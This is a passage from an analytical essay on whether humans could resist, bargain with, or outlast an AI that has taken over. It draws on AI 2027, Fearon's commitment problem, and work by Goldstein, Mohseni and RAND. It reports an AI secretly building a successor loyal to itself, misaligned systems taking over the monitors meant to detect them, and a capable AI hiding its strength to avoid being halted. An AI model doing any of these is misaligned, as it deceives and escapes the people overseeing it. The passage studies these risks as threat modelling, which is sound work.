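A resistance movement might also lack recruits. In the AI 2027 ending where AI takes over, most people would not resist, because the AI has a firm hold on political institutions and trust in it grows with every week that nothing terrible happens. AI 2027's summary adds that people who keep working against the AI lose credibility. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which people have lost influence but may be richer than ever. Few prosperous people will risk their lives for a movement that can offer them only basic food and a hard life.

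Even people who wanted to resist might fear the disruption that success would bring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that once finance, medicine and logistics rely on AI, switching it off can be so disruptive that people feel they have to leave it running. Fallback systems and people who still know how to do the work would make switching it off easier, but they have to exist beforehand. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend similar preparation for the United States, with more resilience and as many long-term options as possible.

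Cotra points out that once an AI can manage with only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced or willing helpers might be enough. A general strike by the other eight billion would then make little difference.

### How the two cases differ

Both cases could be right at different times, the optimistic one when AI systems need tens of millions of workers and the pessimistic one when they need very few. The number of workers needed affects both the power of a strike and what the AI loses when it punishes the wrong people.

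Suppose 1,000 resisters live among ten million people, and the AI looks for them with software as accurate as the best result in the Hertha money-laundering test. It would find about 490 of them and wrongly flag more than 51,000 other people. If the AI needed people to drive its trucks and repair its power lines, imprisoning everyone it flagged would take away workers and probably turn their families against it. If it needed nobody, false alarms would matter little to it beyond the resources spent on force. It wouldn't even need accurate surveillance, because it could clear the whole region of people.

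A second disagreement is about the cost of force. Human governments often leave remote valleys alone because soldiers are expensive and the valleys are worth little. Cheap autonomous weapons would remove the expense, but the land might still not be worth taking, so resisters in a desert or on a mountain could survive for a long time. Mohseni accepts that an AI may leave people where they are if it can get what it wants without taking anything from them, but he expects that an AI with open-ended goals would want their resources sooner or later.

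An outside country would matter most in the years between these extremes, when the AI could replace most workers but not all. A neighbour's support might then make up for the leverage workers were losing.

### Could an AI system keep a deal?

Resisters who cannot win might still get a settlement. They might ask for territory that people govern themselves, with enough farmland and water to live on. Or they might ask for a guaranteed share of the economy's output, or the power to switch off the AI systems.

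Each of these faces Fearon's commitment problem. In his model, the less often a government expects to be weak, the smaller the share it will let rebels keep. That share approaches zero as the chance of weakness does. An AI that never expected to be weak again would have no reason, in this model, to let the resisters keep anything.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's work on war between states to AI with roughly human-level power, and expects commitment problems to be especially severe. AI keeps improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, so people cannot trust it to keep to a deal once it is much stronger. A deal over an off switch is even harder because the deal itself would shift power. An AI that accepted the switch would become weaker, and people who gave it up would lose their main protection.

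Territory has the advantage of a visible boundary. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit their wars by recognising obvious lines, such as a coast. But an AI may have no cities or homeland, in which case people would have no matching border to threaten if the AI violated theirs.

Software could in principle make more believable promises than a human government, since people might inspect its code or build limits into it, but nobody can yet do this reliably. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how countries could show that their AI will not be used to trample others, finds that training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour and lists open technical problems in verifying claims about AI systems. One model's promise also might not bind its successor. In the AI 2027 scenario, a model called Agent-4 is told to build a successor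 that follows the company's rules, but secretly builds one that serves Agent-4.

Outside monitors helped supervise the peace in Aceh, and they could do the same if AI ran only some countries. If AI ran them all, the monitors would presumably be AI systems too. In Mohseni's model, where monitors are drawn from the population they watch, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread among the monitors, and past a certain point those systems take over.

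Mohseni concludes that a device to bind an AI is most likely to work if people build it while they still have leverage, because one negotiated later will reflect the AI's greater strength. In his model, people may prefer to halt AI development before AI becomes independent of them, even though a deal that both sides trusted would be better for everyone. But they may not know when to halt. If people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to appear weaker than it is, even if it means them no harm.

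This might also make it more plausible that wars run long because each side stays uncertain of the other's strength, an explanation Fearon doubted. If one side keeps getting stronger and has reason to hide it, what the other learned about it last year may no longer be true.

The other ending of AI 2027 does include a deal, in which the United States gives a misaligned Chinese AI some resources in space in return for its cooperation. The AI is the weaker party, so the scenario offers little comfort to human resisters who would be bargaining from weakness.

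### Surviving is not winning

Better supplies could lengthen a resistance without improving its chance of winning. If resisters have no chance of winning and the AI has a 50% chance of eliminating them each year, they last two years on average. If hidden farms and good smugglers cut the AI's yearly chance to 10%, they last ten years on average but still lose. They would have gained what Cunningham and colleagues call power to resist, but no power to target.

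Some people would probably survive almost anything. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes his RAND team's search for ways AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that this would be very hard, though not impossible, because people are so numerous and widely dispersed. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves and keep operating without human support. But a few isolated villages would not amount to a resistance, and their survival would not give people back any control.

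Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could take as long as it liked to deal with the survivors, because people would probably never regain control once they had lost it. In AI 2027, by contrast, drones hunt down people in bunkers and on submarines soon after the main attack.

Holding out would help resisters only if something might change in their favour, such as a quarrel between AI systems, a serious malfunction or help from outside. UNITA and the FARC fought on for decades while their opponents changed presidents, lost foreign support and ran short of money. It is unclear whether an AI-run economy would have comparable periods of weakness. In Fearon's model, rebels can start a war only when the government is weak, so a resistance that waited until the AI was secure might never be able to start one.

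Past civil wars may be a poor guide here because the governments in them needed taxpayers and soldiers, and sometimes gave up because the war cost more than the territory was worth. Goldstein excludes AI far stronger than humanity from his analysis because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting, which leaves little to bargain over. He compares such a conflict to people stepping on anthills. In the guerrilla war he does discuss, AI systems rebel against human governments and could pool their money through digital banking and cryptocurrency.

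The nearest precedent may be a government funded by oil. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as an example of rulers who depend less on their citizens. These rulers can pay for the army and the elite without taxing anyone else, and have less reason to listen to the public. This fits Humphreys's finding that oil and diamonds tended to shorten civil wars, perhaps because the money often went to the stronger side. But even oil-rich governments need human soldiers, who can refuse to shoot.
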